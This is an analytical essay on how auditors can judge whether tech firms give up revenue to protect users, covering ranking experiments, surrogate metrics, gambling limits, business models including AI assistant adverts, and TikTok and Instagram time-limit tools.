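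People can value a product even when giving it up makes them slightly happier. Goodman and colleagues estimate that four weeks of Facebook are worth $94 to the average user. In an earlier experiment that Allcott and colleagues cite, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks reported slightly higher wellbeing (0.09 standard deviations). We can't tell from the surveys whether people are wrong about what makes them happy or value Facebook for news of their family and friends even if it doesn't cheer them up.

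None of the standards is best for every product. Reflective preference gives users the most say, but requires them to have thought about the question. Reported wellbeing can pick up effects that users would never attribute to an app, although brief surveys easily miss slow or small ones. Measured harm is hardest to dispute but takes the longest to appear. A firm that chooses its standard after seeing the results will usually find one that makes the feature look good, so the auditor should set the standard beforehand.

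The auditor also has to decide what to compare the product with. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes two tests for software that suggests outings. The first is whether the trip is likely to be worth the journey, and the second is whether it is nearly as good as the best alternative. A restaurant across town can pass the first test and fail the second if there is a better café around the corner. Similarly, a video app can be better for a user than no app but worse than the same app without autoplay. An auditor assessing a wellbeing feature usually needs to compare the product with and without that feature, because the firm will sell the product either way.

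### The case against paternalism

An auditor needs good reasons to decide that people shouldn't want what they keep choosing. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a person's own good is not sufficient grounds for compelling them, partly because people care most about their own welfare and know most about their own circumstances. The field evidence supports this view more than critics of social media tend to admit. About 42% of participants in the digital-addiction experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones, and only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse. A rule that cut everyone's use by a third would take away a lot of time that people are happy to spend on their phones.

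The two-selves model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which is also debatable. Someone who watches cat videos all evening and says the next morning that they should have read a novel may have learned something about themselves, or may just be repeating a respectable opinion about novels. Paying $4.20 for a limit is better evidence than such a remark because it costs money, but the wish for a limit is still no more real than the later wish to watch another video.

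These objections apply mainly to compulsion. Allcott and colleagues favour optional tools over uniform restrictions because people's needs vary so much. In their experiment, some participants could override a limit only after waiting two, five or 20 minutes. The delay gives the temptation time to fade but leaves the decision with the user. The firm can't avoid influencing people, since someone has to decide whether the next video plays automatically, so asking it to choose the setting users would pick in advance is hardly paternalism.

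A collective trap is harder to reconcile with individual choice, because a student who would pay $24 for everyone to quit a platform can't make that happen by changing a setting on their own phone. Only a rule that applied to everyone could do it, and that rule would override the 40% of TikTok users, and the majority of Instagram users, who wouldn't pay for everyone to quit. Mill allowed compulsion to prevent harm to others, but it is far from obvious that he would have counted feeling left out as that kind of harm.

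Mill also restricted his principle to adults. Allcott and colleagues note that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, and may therefore show little interest in limits. If so, an auditor can't treat a 13-year-old's daily return as approval of the product, or a refusal to set a limit as proof that the child doesn't need one. For users that young, the auditor has to rely mostly on measured harm.

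## How often do quality and safety changes increase long-run use?

If protections usually increase long-run use, a firm can protect its users without giving anything up. User welfare and lifetime value would then rarely conflict, and an auditor would learn little from a firm's protections about how much weight it gives to user welfare. If protections usually reduce long-run use, the ones a firm keeps are better evidence that it cares about its users.

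The best current account of the relevant experiments is the August 2026 workshop paper by Sigerson and colleagues. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reported on a similar workshop with 18 participants in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, and concluded that ranking items partly by quality often increases long-term retention. They use "quality" to mean a score that depends on the item and not on the viewer, such as how likely a headline is to be clickbait. The two papers share several authors and cite some of the same experiments, so the later one doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

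### Losses that turned into gains

Facebook once tested sending people only the notifications it judged relevant to them. The time they spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Meta describes the policy as "increasing both user satisfaction and app usage" in the title of its own account of the experiment, which Sigerson and colleagues cite. The result makes obvious commercial sense, because an app loses one of its main ways of bringing people back when they turn off notifications. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) notes that repetitive notifications can feel spammy and make people more likely to turn them off altogether.

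Facebook also tested the opposite change, removing a protection. For a randomly chosen group of users, it removed some of the terms in its ranking formula that push low-quality posts down the feed. The most important of these terms targeted clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most other measures. After two years, they were less active overall than users whose formula kept those terms.

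YouTube made its recommender rank tabloid-style videos, and others it considered "trashy", lower than before. Three weeks later people were watching 0.5% less, but by the three-month mark they were watching more than a holdout group.

Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results. These users put more effort into refining their searches, which could be mistaken for higher engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

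These results are consistent with each other, but the public evidence for them is thin. The YouTube figures come from a YouTube executive quoted in a 2017 book, and the notification result comes from Meta, so both are results that the companies were happy to make public. The filter experiment is harder to dismiss as publicity because the one-month figure comes from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a journalist's book. In all three cases, the workshop papers report the direction of the eventual change but not its size, so an auditor can't work out how much any of these protections added to lifetime value.

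### What a short test misses

A firm that can't wait a year to measure a change's long-run effect needs an early measurement, called a surrogate, to estimate it. The simplest surrogate is the early effect on the same metric. For example, if a change raises daily active users by 1% in its first week, the firm assumes that it will raise them by 1% in six months, or by 1% multiplied by a conversion factor. A more elaborate surrogate combines several early behaviours into a prediction. Either kind can fail if a change affects people in ways that the early measurements don't pick up, such as a slow loss of trust in the feed.

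Retention is especially slow to respond. Participants in the 2026 workshop said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, half of the eventual effect on daily active users takes around a month to appear. Suppose a notification filter immediately reduces an app's daily users by 0.3%, because fewer alerts prompt people to open it. Suppose the filter also brings a gain that eventually reaches 1%, as people learn that the alerts are worth opening, with half of the remaining gain arriving each month.

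| Time since the change | Immediate loss | Gain so far | Net effect on daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | −0.30% | +0.15% | −0.15% |
| 2 weeks | −0.30% | +0.28% | −0.02% |
| 1 month | −0.30% | +0.50% | +0.20% |
| 6 months | −0.30% | +0.98% | +0.68% |

A firm that stops the test after a week will probably reject the filter, while one that waits a month or more will keep it, even if neither cares about its users. The first firm makes a commercial mistake. But if it believed the one-week figure and thought the filter would help users, its refusal still shows that it wouldn't accept the loss it expected in order to help them.

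Facebook may have made this mistake in 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times report, describes a project in which Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. A team trained an algorithm to predict which posts people would call bad and moved those posts down the feed. Objectionable posts became less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a milder version, which demoted more posts but less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce use, and Facebook approved it.

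According to an internal summary, the first results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". A Facebook spokesman told the reporters that the company never makes a News Feed change solely because of its impact on time spent. The early tests can't show whether use would have recovered under the stronger version, as it did at YouTube. If so, Facebook gave up some protection and some long-run use.

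Firms can look for better surrogates for long-run use. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest did this. The researchers studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behaviour that preceded a move to at least three active days in each of the next two. About 4% of these users made that move. Clicks and light browsing across many topics were positively associated with it, but the association turned negative once the researchers accounted for how much each person had been shown. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth remained positively associated with the move.

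Pinterest built these findings into its ranking, along with a penalty for images that people open and abandon within a second. Retention improved in A/B tests. This kind of ranking should reward clickbait less than ranking by clicks, which is probably good for users. However, it also rewards browsing through long chains of related images, which Pinterest's own researchers call a "rabbit hole". Pinterest chose these signals because they predict return visits, so they are no better than retention at showing whether people benefit.

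Surrogates also stop working when teams learn to manipulate them. One workshop participant pointed out that if return visits at seven days have predicted return visits at 60, a team can raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the figure then no longer predicts visits at 60 days.

### How rare are reversals?

Most participants in the 2026 workshop thought that the early and late effects of a change usually point in the same direction. They suspected that published work exaggerates reversals because they are more interesting to read about. Microsoft, for instance, found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

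The largest public check is *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which covers 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test groups in total. It used the first 14 days of each test to predict the average outcome over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the actual result. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. No change that looked worth launching on the early prediction turned out to significantly harm the metric at two months.

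The 95% agreement is weaker evidence for slow-acting protections than it appears. Most of the changes had no significant effect by either measure, which counts as agreement. The two-week prediction identified only 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the two-month results. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which makes agreement more likely. A two-month test would miss a reversal that takes a year, like the one in Facebook's notification test.

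Missing a third of the good changes can still make business sense. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running 53% more tests would make up for the missed launches, and a firm that tests for two weeks instead of two months has time for up to four times as many tests. But the changes whose benefits take longest to appear are the most likely to be missed. A firm could therefore keep discarding slow-acting protections even if nobody there has decided to put profit before users.

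Participants also said reversals are more common in three areas: changes to quality or relevance signals, aggressive charging in games (which raises revenue until players leave), and some pricing tests in which early bookings are misleading. So even if the overall rate is low, the rate among protections may be much higher. Suppose a platform runs 10,000 tests in a year, and 200 of them change its quality filters. If 30 tests reverse and 20 of those are filter tests, the overall rate is 0.3%, but the rate for filters is 10%.

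Nobody outside the platforms knows how often these changes increase long-run use, and the platforms may not know either. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams usually end routine experiments early if the effects are very large, and are especially quick to stop those that look bad. If a protection cut use by 3% in its first week, the team would probably end the test, even if use would have recovered within a year. Short tests also leave out people who don't open the app during the test, including those the product has already driven away who might return to a calmer version.

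Some forms of restraint seem to reduce use for as long as anyone has measured. Pinterest ran an experiment for more than a year on badges, the small markers that show something new is waiting. The badges raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later, so removing them to disturb people less would have reduced Pinterest's daily users.

Replacing an engagement-based feed with a mostly chronological one, as critics often propose, causes a larger drop in use. When Facebook and Instagram tried this on some users in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. It's doubtful whether the change protected anyone, because Cunningham and colleagues note that it also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

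Whether a change increases long-run use seems to depend on what it removes. Removing things that people regret opening, such as clickbait and irrelevant alerts, can increase use once people have had time to notice. Removing something that reliably brings people back is more likely to reduce long-run use, so an auditor should give a firm more credit for doing so if it also helps users.

### Were users better off?

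A rise in long-run use doesn't show that a change helped people, because retention is a poor measure of welfare. Few of these experiments measured welfare separately, and when firms did, the results were mostly disappointing.

In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, such as conversations with friends and family, and presented this as good for people's wellbeing. It kept a holdout group on the old ranking for six months and then surveyed 100,000 people. General wellbeing did not differ between people on the old and new rankings. In another test, the new ranking increased the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. Satisfaction with Facebook is narrower than wellbeing and closer to what a business would want to measure for commercial reasons.

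The null result doesn't prove that the change had no effect on wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures of this kind by less than 0.05 standard deviations, an effect that is hard to detect even with large samples. Publishers also adapt to a new ranking, and people in a holdout group can see the posts that result. If the change made the whole platform better or worse, that might not show up in a comparison between two groups of its users.

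Product changes affect narrower measures more readily than general wellbeing. When Instagram hid likes, for example, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not change. One platform told the 2024 workshop that it can reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but that making people happier in general is quite difficult. An auditor can test a firm's promise to reduce bullying or messages from strangers.

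Meta's engineers have since published two accounts of sending fewer notifications on Instagram. Meta (2022) described sending notifications mainly to people whose behaviour would change as a result, which cut the volume substantially with no decline in engagement. The 2025 system scores how likely someone is to engage with a notification, then lowers the score if the notification resembles others that person has recently received. If the penalties are 30% for the same author and 20% for the same type, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50, and a notification that scored 0.6 with no penalties is sent instead.

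Meta presents the 2025 system as an improvement in user experience, but its evidence is a lower volume of notifications and a higher click-through rate, the share of notifications that people click. That rate can rise even if people click less. If someone goes from clicking two notifications out of ten to one out of four, their rate rises from 20% to 25%. Most people would probably welcome fewer repetitive alerts, but neither post reports that the company gave anything up or that users' wellbeing measurably improved.

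Independent researchers have measured both use and welfare in the same experiment. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit or X. For six months around the 2024 American election, a browser extension showed some participants more posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and gave others extra news from credible sources, while a control group kept their ordinary feeds. The extension let the researchers run the test without relying on the platforms.

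Across all the new rankings, active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Hostility between supporters of the two main parties fell slightly. Wellbeing did not change detectably, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The ranking that also pushed down insults and outrage, the closest to an ordinary quality filter, did not significantly worsen those experiences.

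The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens, so the study may understate what a platform could achieve. Even so, similar changes affected use differently on different platforms, so an auditor can't assume that a filter that increased long-run use at YouTube would do the same elsewhere.

### Limits and breaks in gambling

Online gambling operators have offered spending limits for years and record every bet, so their data might show whether protected customers stay longer. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) cites earlier research in which people who had set voluntary limits were more likely to be customers a year later. A separate study, *The effects of voluntary deposit limit-setting on long-term online gambling expenditure* (Griffiths, Auer and Hopfgartner, 2020), found that among the most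 intense gamblers, those who had set limits spent significantly less a year later than those who hadn't. If limits caused both results, the operator would face the same trade-off as the firm with the break reminder.

Neither result shows that limits were the cause, because the gamblers chose whether to set them. Those who do may be unusually careful, or may already plan to keep gambling for a long time. They are also a small minority. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a 2024 review, describes a study of almost 50,000 gamblers in which only 1.31% used the limit-setting tool. In another study, messages encouraging people to set a limit raised the share who did so from 0.08% to 0.71%.

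Bettors in Norway must have a loss limit but can choose its size. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025) examined 104,413 customers of the country's horse-racing operator. Those who chose a monthly limit of up to 5,000 kroner (about €500) in 2021 spent an average of 7,885 kroner in 2023, while those who chose between 12,001 and 20,000 kroner spent an average of 153,602. The operator's software rated 2% of the first group and 46% of the second as having a moderate or high risk of gambling problems. Because heavy gamblers choose high limits, a simple comparison between the groups can't show what effect the limits had. The study also estimated how likely customers were to bet at all in 2023. Among men, the likelihood was highest for those with limits of 20,001 to 50,000 kroner, and among women for those with limits of 5,001 to 12,000, but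 self-selection affects this comparison too.

Studying a compulsory break avoids the bias that arises when players choose whether to take one. In August 2021, the operator SkillOnNet began imposing a one-hour break from gambling on British casino players after their tenth deposit in a day. Auer and Griffiths compared the 27 days before the change with the 27 days after it. Among players who made ten deposits in a day, the share who made no more that day rose from 27% to 68%. The next day, 59% deposited money, compared with 58% before the change, and the share who placed a bet rose from 66% to 71%.

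The break therefore strongly protected players for one day, and the operator had no fewer of these customers the next day. However, the comparison wasn't randomised, and Auer works for neccton, which sells player-protection software. Some players who came back the next day may also have been making up for the lost hour, in which case the break only postponed part of their gambling.

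## How does the way a product earns money change the incentive?

The compulsory gambling break probably cost SkillOnNet money that day, because a casino earns from each bet. If its players had paid a flat monthly fee, an hour's break would have cost it nothing. An auditor therefore needs to know how a product makes money to tell whether a protection sacrifices revenue. Most products sell adverts, charge a flat subscription, charge for each unit of use, or are free to download and sell extras inside the app.

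### One reminder under four business models

Suppose an AI assistant costs $0.20 an hour to run and a typical customer uses it for 60 hours a month, so serving that customer costs $12. The customer pays a flat $20 a month, which leaves a margin of $8. With 5% monthly churn, lifetime value is $8 / 0.05 = $160. The firm then adds a break reminder that cuts use by 10%. Serving cost drops to $10.80, the margin rises to $9.20, and lifetime value rises to $184, although customers stay subscribed no longer than before. If the reminder annoyed some customers into leaving, lifetime value would still be higher than $160 as long as churn stayed below 5.75%.

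Now suppose the assistant is free and earns the same $20 from adverts, in proportion to hours of use. An extra hour brings in 33 cents and costs 20 cents in computing, so it adds 13 cents of profit. The reminder still saves $1.20 in computing but loses $2 in adverts, and lifetime value falls to $144. A firm that charged users 33 cents an hour would lose the same amount. With in-app purchases, the reminder loses money only if people who spend less time in the app cut their purchases by more than 6%.

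| Source of the $20 a month | Profit from an extra hour | Lifetime value with the reminder | The reminder pays if churn is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | −$0.20 | $184 | 5.75% |
| Adverts, in proportion to hours | +$0.13 | $144 | 4.5% |
| Pay-per-use | +$0.13 | $144 | 4.5% |
| In-app purchases, if spending falls by 3% | −$0.20, unless the user buys something | $172 | 5.4% |

The gain under subscription comes entirely from the high cost of running the assistant. If a film service also charged $20 a month but spent only $1 of it serving each customer, the same reminder would raise lifetime value from $380 to $382. A company selling a subscription assistant therefore has a much stronger reason to shorten sessions than one selling a film subscription.

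### Where each model makes protection expensive

Subscription firms still have some reasons to want people to use their products more. Frequent users may be less likely to cancel, and those who keep hitting a usage limit may upgrade to a more expensive plan. But the most profitable customer is one who pays and never logs in, because that customer costs nothing to serve and, at 5% churn, is worth $400. Emailing such customers to remind them that they can cancel would be a much bigger sacrifice for the firm than showing a break reminder.

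At the other extreme, a subscriber who uses the assistant for 150 hours a month costs $30 to serve and loses the firm $10. A cap on messages would protect the firm from this loss and might also help the user get to sleep. An auditor can check whether the firm lets users pay to exceed the cap. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), for example, OpenAI lets free users turn off adverts if they accept fewer daily messages, so it trades messages against advertising income.

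Under pay-per-use pricing, customers have a reason to stop because they can see the bill growing. The firm has the opposite incentive, since it earns less when a job finishes sooner. A spending cap costs the firm its margin on any use above the cap, but preventing one shocking bill may keep a customer for years.

When a product earns money from in-app purchases, time limits may cost the firm much less than spending limits. Suppose a game has 1,000 players, of whom 20 spend $50 a month each and the rest spend nothing. Break reminders for the other 980 cost the firm no revenue, but a monthly cap of $30 would cut its revenue from $1,000 to $600. Some games also stop play until the player either waits or pays to continue, which is a way of selling things even if it looks like a break.

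How much an extra hour of use adds to advertising income depends on what advertisers pay for. If they pay each time someone sees an advert, more hours usually mean more money. If they pay for clicks or sales, an hour that leads to neither adds nothing.

### Choosing between adverts and subscriptions

Many firms combine adverts with subscriptions and have to decide when to show adverts to people who don't pay. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models an AI service that makes this choice for every question. Answers with and without an advert cost the same to produce. An advert earns money immediately if the user reads the answer instead of going elsewhere. An ad-free answer earns nothing at the time, but a user who has had more of them is more likely to return, and eventually subscribes. Users who have seen more adverts are more likely to leave.

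The firm does best by showing an advert when

**expected advert revenue now ≥ future profit lost by showing the advert**

If an advert earns 5 cents when read and the user has an 80% chance of reading it, its expected revenue is 4 cents. If leaving it out would add 6 cents to the present value of future profit, the firm should leave it out. The case for leaving it out is stronger when the user strongly dislikes adverts or the firm gives more weight to future income. When one more ad-free answer would persuade someone to subscribe, a higher subscription price also favours leaving the advert out, while a higher cost of serving subscribers favours showing it.

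Competition from other services also pushes the firm towards ad-free answers, but this result follows partly from the researchers' assumption that rivals increase the long-run advantage of ad-free answers. In their simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, showing adverts every time brought in money early but drove users away and slowed subscription growth. The simulation illustrates the model's assumptions about users but doesn't test them on real people. If those assumptions are roughly right, a firm with no concern for its users will still limit its adverts, so restraint alone is weak evidence that a firm places positive weight on users' welfare.

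Zhang and colleagues also examine when the most profitable choice is best for welfare, which they define as the firm's payoff plus the user's benefit. In effect, they compare a commercial firm, whose welfare weight is 0, with a firm whose weight is 1. They prove that the two firms make the same choice if the profit at stake is large enough, so they can disagree only when the commercial firm is close to indifferent.

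This offers limited reassurance, because "close to indifferent" can cover a wide range. Suppose the user's benefit or loss is at most 1 cent per question, or per period after subscribing. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in the simulations, the proof guarantees agreement only if one option earns the firm over 40 cents more per question than the other. An advert worth 4 cents is far below that threshold, so the two firms may or may not agree about it. They can also agree on a choice that harms users. If an advert earns the firm 50 cents and leaves the user 1 cent worse off, both firms will show it.

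### Adverts in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States on 9 February 2026, on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, which costs $8 a month. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In principles published before the test, OpenAI pledged not to optimise for time spent. It also promised that adverts would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that there would always be a paid tier without adverts. It wrote that it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. OpenAI's case for adverts is partly that they benefit users, since the income pays for wider free access.

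The way OpenAI sells adverts reduces the revenue it loses by keeping its pledge about time. By the end of August, most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or on outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). A three-minute chat about tents may therefore earn more than an evening discussing philosophy. Longer use still creates more chances to show an advert, but at the August rate adverts were bringing in only $1 billion a year, or about a dollar per weekly ChatGPT user, many of whom saw no adverts. A Go subscription brings in $96 a year.

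These adverts give OpenAI a stronger reason to steer conversations towards things people can buy than to prolong them. The promise of independent answers addresses this danger, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't see the training data or fine-tuning that might tilt answers towards a product. In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from the adverts, but gave no figures. Trust would also stay high if answers were tilted too subtly to notice.

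OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, rule out adverts in conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. The stated aims are to protect users' trust and to give advertisers a suitable environment. Keeping adverts out of discussions of self-harm probably loses OpenAI little revenue, since few brands would want to appear there. Protecting users in financial hardship seems more likely to conflict with earning revenue, because a lender might pay well to reach someone short of money, and OpenAI accepts adverts for personal loans from approved American advertisers.

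Under the same rule, if a lonely user talks to ChatGPT for four hours and OpenAI recognises the situation, it shows no adverts but still pays for the computing. A break reminder would then save OpenAI money, unless the user's attachment to ChatGPT also leads to a subscription or to other conversations that do carry adverts.

### Anthropic's ad-free commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic took the opposite position in *Claude is a space to think*, which promises that its assistant Claude will remain free of adverts and sponsored recommendations. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without adverts can look for the cause, but adverts would add an incentive to sell the user something. Anthropic argued that even adverts clearly separate from Claude's replies would reward the company for getting people to use Claude longer and more often, and that advertising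 incentives tend to spread through a company once it depends on the revenue.

The commitment to stay ad-free removes one incentive, but Anthropic still has a reason to keep users coming back, since subscribers who stop using the product eventually stop paying. The commitment's cost to Anthropic is unclear, because a company that earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions may do better without adverts anyway. Being ad-free also helps it compete. Business Today reported that month that Anthropic had run advertising campaigns about its stance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the campaigns "dishonest". Anthropic acknowledged that other companies could reasonably choose differently, and said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the policy.

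Researchers disagree about how much users gain from going without adverts. The experiments by Goodman and colleagues suggest that Facebook's adverts are a real nuisance to the average user. But *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) describes a study of 53,083 Facebook users, about a quarter of whom had been randomly chosen never to have adverts in their news feeds. The seven researchers, four of whom worked at Meta, measured how much people would need to be paid to give up Facebook and found no significant difference between the groups. Because the sample was large enough for precise estimates, they concluded that the adverts either do little harm or have benefits that offset it, such as helping people discover products.

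The experiment also can't settle the argument about incentives. It removed adverts from some people's feeds, but both groups used a product designed by a company that makes most of its money from advertising. If that business model makes Facebook more habit-forming for everyone, comparing the groups won't reveal the harm.

### Agents that work while the user is away

An AI agent can work while its user is asleep. A break reminder is then useless, and the agent's working hours are a poor measure of whether the user is overusing the product. The user instead needs protection against wasted money and unwanted actions.

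Suppose each attempt at a task costs the firm 30 cents, and a pay-per-use customer pays 50 cents per attempt. The firm makes 40 cents if the agent succeeds on the second attempt and $2 if it needs ten, so it profits when the agent keeps trying after it should have stopped. Under a flat subscription, ten attempts cost the firm $3 and bring in no extra revenue, so it may prefer an agent that gives up too early. A rule that stops the agent after three failures would therefore reduce the firm's profit under pay-per-use but save it money under a subscription.

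If an AI agent shops while nobody is watching the screen, an ordinary advert has no audience, so a seller would have to pay to influence the agent's choice. The user might never see the alternatives. Anthropic says that users, not advertisers, should initiate dealings with outside businesses, and that it wants Claude to handle purchases on that basis. Anthropic will forgo more revenue by keeping this rule if sellers begin offering large commissions.

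### Lawsuits, regulators and reputation

Some of the strongest commercial reasons for protecting users don't appear in revenue per user. Lawsuits matter most for the rare, severe harms that retention figures miss. One $5 million settlement for every million users costs $5 per user, which is more than the $3.06 lost on the unprofitable break reminder in the earlier example. But courts deal mainly with harm that someone can prove and trace to the product, so a person who loses half an hour's sleep every night is unlikely to sue.

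Regulators can make milder harms expensive too. Suppose a platform earns $60 a year from each user and faces a European fine of 6% of its global turnover, which is $3.60 per user worldwide. If a fifth of its users are European, the fine comes to $18 for each of them. A reminder that removes a 25% chance of the fine is worth $4.50 per European user, so a purely commercial firm would ship one that costs $3.06 per user, but only in Europe.

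Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores if it breaks their rules. If each user is worth $160 to the company and depends on the store for access, cutting the chance of permanent removal by one percentage point is worth $1.60 per user. The company would lose less from removal if people could also use the product in a browser.

Advertisers care about what appears beside their brands. OpenAI's list of unsuitable conversations includes self-harm, but also profanity and political persuasion. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced further work on brand suitability in October. This pressure can keep adverts away from distressing material, but advertisers have little reason to object to a cheerful four-hour conversation.

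A firm may also protect users to keep its staff. If an unpopular launch would drive away ten engineers who cost $1 million each to replace, avoiding it saves $10 million. That is 10 cents per user for a product with 100 million users, but $10 per user for one with a million. Protecting users also improves a firm's public reputation, but mostly when people can see the protection. A firm can publicise a break reminder, for example, but people won't notice a midnight notification it decided not to send.

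The table below leaves out these outside pressures and assumes that the product is costly to run and churn stays the same. A feature marked as a sacrifice can still pay for itself if it persuades enough people to stay, as YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos may have done.

| Feature | Advertising | Flat subscription | Pay-per-use | In-app purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder or time limit that reduces use | Sacrifice if adverts pay by the view | Saves money | Sacrifice | Sacrifice if lost sales exceed the saving |
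| Fewer late-night notifications | Sacrifice if people see fewer adverts | Saves money | Sacrifice | Sacrifice if the notifications led to sales |
| Filter that demotes clickbait | Sacrifice if people watch less | Saves money if people watch less | Sacrifice if people watch less | Little effect unless sales fall |
| No adverts in sensitive conversations | Sacrifice if advertisers would have paid | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
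| Limit on spending | Does not apply | Does not apply | Sacrifice | Sacrifice |
| Reminder to cancel an unused plan | Does not apply | Sacrifice | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Agent that stops after repeated failures | Saves money unless the firm loses a commission | Saves money | Sacrifice | Saves money unless sales fall |

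## What do time limits and break reminders on social media show?

A social network funded by adverts probably loses money when a break reminder works, so its decisions about reminders can be conflict cases. Firms seldom explain such decisions in public, but lawsuits by American states have revealed internal test results and messages from TikTok and Instagram. The European Commission has also examined some of TikTok's tools.

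### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In March 2023, TikTok gave under-18s a default screen-time limit of 60 minutes a day, with the stated aim of helping them manage their time. The limit is a prompt that teenagers can easily bypass or disable.

TikTok's internal aims became public by accident after Kentucky sued the company in October 2024. The state had blacked out the confidential passages in its complaint, but Kentucky Public Radio could recover them by copying and pasting. A judge then sealed the complaint at the state's request, but reporters had already read it. *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that in a TikTok experiment the time-limit prompt reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a fall of 1.4%. Kentucky says TikTok did not then try to make the limit more effective.

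According to the complaint, one of TikTok's three measures of the limit's success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and none was a fall in teenagers' screen time. If the limit cut their use by more than 10%, the company planned to "revisit the design". An executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the feature only on condition that it had minimal effect on TikTok's "core metrics". Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) report in *States probed TikTok for years* that a project manager said "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and that another employee wanted the tool to contribute to daily active users and retention.

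TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He added that TikTok had voluntarily launched its default limits, parental controls, and private accounts for under-16s. His objection about cherry-picking deserves some weight. Lawyers trying to win a case chose the passages, the news reports name only one of the three success measures, and an employee's chat message may not represent company policy. The complaint is under seal, so outsiders can't easily read the quotations in context.

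The experiment is better evidence than the quotations, at least about the prompt's effect. After the change, the average teenager still used TikTok for 47 minutes more than the limit. The 1.5-minute fall in average use could hide a real benefit to a few, since the average would fall by the same amount if one teenager in 20 cut half an hour and the rest ignored the prompt. Even so, the limit-setting tool that Allcott and colleagues tested cut use by 22 minutes a day. Their participants were adults who had chosen their own limits, whereas TikTok imposed one on teenagers and let them dismiss it.

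The small effect is weak evidence of motive, because user protection and the company's interests don't conflict when the company sacrifices almost nothing by adding a prompt. Zhu's condition is more informative. If the complaint reports it fairly, TikTok had decided before launch to reject a version that required a noticeably larger sacrifice, which an auditor can rarely learn from the launch itself.

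The 10% threshold is harder to interpret. It amounts to almost 11 minutes a day, seven times the drop that TikTok measured, so a firm prepared to lose 9% of teenagers' time before reconsidering would be giving up quite a lot. "Revisit the design" might also mean only checking for a fault. The threshold doesn't necessarily contradict Zhu's condition either, because if teenagers account for a tenth of all viewing, a 10% drop among them reduces the total by only 1%.

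The project manager's remark also has an innocent reading. TikTok may have wanted teenagers to notice how long they had been watching and then decide for themselves whether to continue. A teenager who sees the prompt and knowingly carries on has, in a sense, managed their time. But a firm with that aim would want to find out whether teenagers felt more in control, and the only success measure on record concerns press coverage. Allyn and colleagues also quote another internal document, which states that "Minors do not have executive function to control their screen time", so somebody at TikTok doubted that such a prompt could work on teenagers.

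### Take a Break on Instagram

Instagram introduced Take a Break in December 2021. It suggests a ten-minute pause once a session passes a set length, and users originally had to switch it on themselves. Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in a blog post at the launch that in early tests more than 90% of teenagers who turned it on kept it on. He did not say how many had turned it on.

That number became public in August 2026, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, accusing it of designing its apps to hook children and misleading the public about the risks. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that, according to an internal document, only 1.8% of teenagers used the feature at one point. Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed the figure.

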